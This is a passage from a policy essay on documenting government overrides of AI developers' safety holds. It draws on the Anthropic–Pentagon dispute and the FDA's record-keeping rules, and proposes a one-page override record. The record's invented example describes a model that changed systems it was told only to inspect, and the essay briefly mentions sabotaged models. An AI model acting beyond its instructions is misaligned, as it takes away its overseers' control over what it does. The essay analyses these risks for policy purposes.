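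The evidence on how overrides affect open debate is mostly prediction. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited 38 employees of major AI companies who warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. Both groups were supporting one side in the lawsuit, and the employees were still speaking publicly when they gave their warning. Their fear is still plausible, because Emil Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press against the company in his risk memorandum. A developer that read the memorandum would have a reason to raise its next safety problem in private, or not at all. Lin's ruling that the government had retaliated unlawfully should reassure developers somewhat,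 though the D.C. Circuit later upheld a separate exclusion.

The disputes are harder to link to changes in safety testing. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, so the ruling did not stop developers from finding and announcing faults. But nobody in government was known to want that model released, and the worked example predicts less testing only where a developer expects an override. OpenAI was also revising its safety rules in 2026, but apparently for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

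Anthropic changed what it tells the government during the dispute over Fable 5, when it promised to report serious ways around its safeguards. Reporting a new flaw may give the department grounds for another order, but concealing one would break the promise and also risk an order. Developers that have made no such promise have only the incentive to conceal flaws.

Anthropic also appears to have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British AI Security Institute, but at the White House's request, so this is weak evidence of whether developers test less when they expect an override.

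The best place to look for that effect is the uses the Pentagon insisted on. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses can no longer forbid autonomous weapons if its tests go badly, so it has one less reason to measure how often its model would pick the wrong target. It might still run the tests to improve the product or to protect itself in court. Comparing what Anthropic and its competitors tested for military customers before and after January 2026 would help settle the question, but much of that work is probably classified.

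## What records an override should leave and who should answer for it

To judge an override afterward, an outsider needs to know what the staff advised, who disagreed and who made the final decision. The FDA has required its employees to record this since the 1970s, though they have not always done so.

### What the FDA has to write down

Section 10.70 of the agency's regulations, as published at FindLaw, requires the administrative file on every significant decision to include the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter and to "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Anyone who worked on the matter may add a signed memo. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, so a manager who disagrees with a reviewer has to write a separate one. A memo that stays out of the file has "no status or effect", which makes it harder for officials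 to keep their real reasons elsewhere.

Under section 10.75 of the Code of Federal Regulations, "Internal agency review of decisions", a supervisor can review a subordinate's decision, for instance at a manufacturer's request, but must rely on what is already in the file. If the manufacturer brings new information, the matter goes back to the lower-level staff. A company therefore can't properly win over a senior official with data that the reviewers have never seen.

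Neither rule makes the file public. Congress required publication for new drugs in 2007, in section 355(l) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must post its reviews online within 30 days. The reviews include a summary of any disagreements within the review team, how the agency resolved them, and why any official did not concur. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final, though a center director can still overrule the reviewers.

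The 2007 law does not cover refusals, emergency authorizations or tobacco products. The FDA did not promise to publish its reviews of emergency authorizations until November 2020, after the disputes over hydroxychloroquine and plasma. Its memo on Glas's fruit-flavored vapes also came late.

Devices have a weaker rule, section 360g-1, which Congress added in July 2012. The FDA must summarize its reasons for any significant device decision, including controversies and how it resolved them, according to Counsel Stack's *Agency documentation and review of significant decisions regarding devices*. But it only has to give the summary to the manufacturer, on request. The rule therefore protects companies from unexplained refusals better than it protects patients from devices cleared over reviewers' objections.

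FDA scientists who lose an argument with a superior can also appeal. Under a January 2009 procedure, the dispute first goes up through the scientist's own center. If that doesn't resolve it, a board of senior officials checks whether the center followed its process and gave the dissent a fair hearing, and advises the commissioner.

The Menaflex affair probably prompted none of these rules. The FDA revised its regulations on administrative practice in 1979, according to the Federal Register, and the drug law and the dispute procedure also came before reporters exposed the lobbying over the implant. The device law came later and covers 510(k) decisions like the one on Menaflex, but it mainly helps manufacturers, who had their own complaints about unexplained refusals.

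Officials had ignored existing rules. JD Supra quotes the FDA's investigators admitting to "multiple departures from processes, procedures, and practices". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA Medical Device Approval Based on Politics, Not Science* (2009) adds that FDA employees cut wording from a letter to the manufacturer that would have documented the special treatment the company received in choosing the outside panel. Section 10.70 protects only finished documents, so it might not have stopped employees from editing a draft.

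### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled her reviewers to approve eteplirsen, Sarepta's first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The main study compared the drug with a placebo for 24 weeks in only 12 boys. All of them then took the drug, and researchers compared their walking with the records of untreated boys from outside the study. Another study measured dystrophin, the muscle protein these patients lack. Its average level in 12 boys rose from 0.16 percent of normal to 0.44 percent after 48 weeks.

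Both sides accepted that the drug raised dystrophin slightly, but they disagreed about whether such a small increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, the test for accelerated approval. Woodcock argued that even very low levels might slow a fatal disease. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the drug, replied that there was no evidence that so small an increase had any benefit, and called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo". Unger appealed under the dispute procedure, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug that September.

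The agency published unusually frank memos from both sides. They show that Woodcock circulated a draft of her decision before Unger had finished his review, and that she said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" to keep developing similar drugs. Insurers could read Unger's objections, and within weeks Anthem, one of the largest, said it would not pay for eteplirsen.

Later evidence has done little to support Woodcock. Sarepta had to finish another trial of eteplirsen by 2021, but the trial fell years behind. In November 2025 the company reported results for two drugs that work the same way on other mutations. After 96 weeks, patients taking them did only slightly better on a stair-climbing test than patients on a placebo, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is a bad sign for eteplirsen, but it doesn't prove that the drug fails.

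The record on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, had a different problem. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because the drug did not seem to work. When it analyzed all the data, it found signs in one trial that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but still no benefit in the other. FDA officials worked closely with Biogen to interpret these results and approved the drug in June 2021.

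In December 2022, staff of two House committees reported that the FDA had broken its own rules on documenting its contacts with Biogen. The agency counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with the company in the year from July 2019. The investigators found dozens more that it had not written up, and said nobody could establish the true total. They also criticized the FDA for writing a briefing document with Biogen for the agency's outside advisers.

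The FDA published its statisticians' dissent on aducanumab, so readers could see that the agency's experts disagreed, but not how far private conversations with Biogen had shaped the decision to approve the drug. Biogen dropped it in 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to settle whether it worked.

### Interference that nobody reports

Neither case depended on an order from a politician, and staff rarely record such orders. In April 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that four federal health agencies, including the FDA, had no procedures that defined political interference in scientific decisions or told employees how to report it. The agencies received no formal internal reports of interference from 2010 through 2021, although that period includes the fight over hydroxychloroquine.

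Some employees told GAO they had seen what they believed was interference but did not report it because they feared retaliation, did not know how to, or assumed their leaders already knew. GAO recommended written procedures and training, and the health department agreed. Better procedures would help people who didn't know where to complain, but not those who were afraid to. Requiring the official who applies the pressure to record it would be safer.

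### The Pentagon's four pages

The law required Pete Hegseth to leave a record when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that all but one of the supporting documents dated from after Hegseth's public announcement. The exception was a contractor's report from February 26, two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks Hegseth later cited. The government also added to the record two declarations that Michael had written for the lawsuit.

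Congress had tried to prevent such a thin justification by requiring the secretary, under Section 3252, to send congressional committees a discussion of the less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The record also contained nothing about the department's own tests of each new version of Claude, or why those tests might miss a sabotaged one. The FDA's rule would have required the file to include the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter, and some of them might have raised that question.

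Judge Rita Lin inferred from the dates that officials had probably written the record to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel exclusion under the other statute, so officials can win in court even with little documentation.

### The secret review of new models

Outsiders know even less about how the government reviews frontier models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the review framework, its legal authority and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

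On October 30 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the main documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before its release. The government cited a draft executive order from May as its legal authority, but withheld the draft as privileged. If officials used this process to rush out a model despite its developer's doubts, the public would probably never find out.

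Semafor partly defends the secrecy. It concedes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but suggests that with AI "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the science of testing is so young. It also argues that the government has good reason to keep what it learns about a model's hacking abilities secret.

Tests can stay secret and still have an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, whose staff already have security clearances, also assess the models. It also recommends publishing the criteria for choosing the partners who get early access.

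### What AI companies and agencies must disclose

State laws require more openness from developers than the federal government requires of itself. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

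These laws would make part of an override public. If officials forced the release of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have to publish a risk assessment with it, and readers might learn that the company had doubts. But neither law requires the company to disclose whether a government ordered the release. If the hold stayed in place, the company would not have to publish a release report.

The federal government's rule on waivers for its own AI systems is closer to what an override needs. M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide for human oversight.

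The agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements for a particular system, but only after a risk assessment and a written finding that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. But the memo governs safeguards that agencies apply to their own systems, not a developer's safety hold. It also exempts national security systems, where officials are most likely to want an override.

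### A one-page override record

Congress could require a similar record for every release override. In the invented example below, the Pentagon wants a hosted model that its developer has withheld because the model sometimes exceeds its instructions.

| Entry | What the official must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The signer's name and office, the date and time, and anyone who asked for the order | The defense secretary, March 3, 4:10 p.m., at the request of the White House chief of staff |
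| What it allows | The model, the hold, and the exact use or release | Model X, withheld since February 20; hosted access for one network defense unit |
| Legal basis | The statute, and the finding it requires | Defense Production Act, section 101; the contract is necessary for national defense |
| Developer's objection | Up to 300 words, signed by the developer and unedited | "In 6 of 200 tests, the model changed systems we had told it only to inspect." |
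| Evidence | Tests and their dates, staff recommendations and dissents, and milder options considered | Government tests on March 1 and 2; two of five testers advised waiting; an older model missed the intrusion |
| Conditions | Limits on use, monitoring, and grounds for stopping | A person approves every change; the commander suspends access after any unapproved one |
| Expiry | A date within 90 days; any renewal needs a new record | May 2 |
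| Liability | Who pays for harm, and under what authority | The government, under a signed indemnity, except for faults the developer concealed |
| Publication | The date, and a reason for each omission | April 2; details of the fault omitted until the developer repairs it |

A cabinet secretary or agency head with the legal power to order the override should sign it, even if the president wanted it. Courts can review a secretary's reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not a president's, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that law. Congress can also call a secretary to testify, while White House aides often refuse. The secretary would then have to answer for the decision, even if it was someone else's idea.

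The first entry must also name whoever asked for the order. Otherwise a president's adviser could press for an override and leave a department head to take the blame. Recording the time of the order and the dates of the tests would show whether officials had the evidence when they decided or went looking for it afterward.

The developer should write its own objection because officials could easily make it sound weaker than it is. Officials could reply in a separate document but not change the text, just as FDA managers cannot rewrite a final review. The FDA's ban on "intemperate remarks" and "undocumented charges" would also be worth copying, since a company might otherwise use its 300 words as a press release. Signing the objection would also put some pressure on a developer that had declared a hold without real evidence, because it would have to show how little it had or risk prosecution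 for lying to the government.

The liability entry would require officials to decide before a release who bears the liability, a question the makers of Agent Orange spent years fighting over afterward. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, already lets the government promise to cover defense contractors for unusually hazardous risks. If officials refused to make that promise, they would have to write that the developer bears the risk, and the developer could cite that entry when it asked a court to stop the order.

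Hegseth's letters to Congress show that officials can fill in a required document without giving the required reasons. A developer should have no duty to comply until it receives a complete record, and a court should be able to suspend an order if an answer plainly has no substance. This approach borrows from the FDA's rule that a document outside the file has no effect, and it would give an official in a hurry a good reason to complete the record. GAO should get a copy on the day of signing, because the president can't fire its head. It could later check whether each override ended on time and whether its conditions were followed.

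### Secrecy and speed

Concerns about secrecy are real, but they rarely justify withholding the whole record of an override. Officials will object that some overrides have to stay secret because a public record might reveal that the military has a model with fewer safeguards, or expose an unrepaired fault to attackers. The cyber director's office said that releasing its records could cause "grave damage" to national security, yet it disclosed the framework's title, date and length in its index. The Pentagon put its entire administrative record on Anthropic in the court's public file. In many cases officials could at least publish who signed an order, under what law and until when.

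Officials who withhold parts of an override record could follow California's rule for developers. A company that redacts a safety document to protect trade secrets or security must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If even the existence of an override had to stay secret, the full record could go to the congressional intelligence committees. The developer should send its objection directly to the committees so that they need not rely on the department's account of it. The record would become public on a fixed date unless the official who signed the override gave the committees a new reason for delay.

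Speed is less of a problem, because one page takes little time to write. Michael produced four in one business day. Testing the model and considering alternatives take longer, and an official facing an attack may have only an hour. The law could let that official issue a 72-hour order after completing only the entries on who, what, legal basis and expiry, with the developer's objection attached. The order would lapse unless the rest of the record followed. Officials might issue one short order after another to avoid giving reasons, so Congress should allow only one per hold.

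Officials who don't want to leave a record can avoid giving orders. A telephone call about a developer's next contract could have the same effect as an override and leave no written record. Technology companies already publish how many government demands for user data they receive, and AI developers could do the same for official requests to release, delay or change a model. After what happened to Anthropic, few companies would want to be the first. A law requiring every large developer to report these requests would give officials less reason to single one out.
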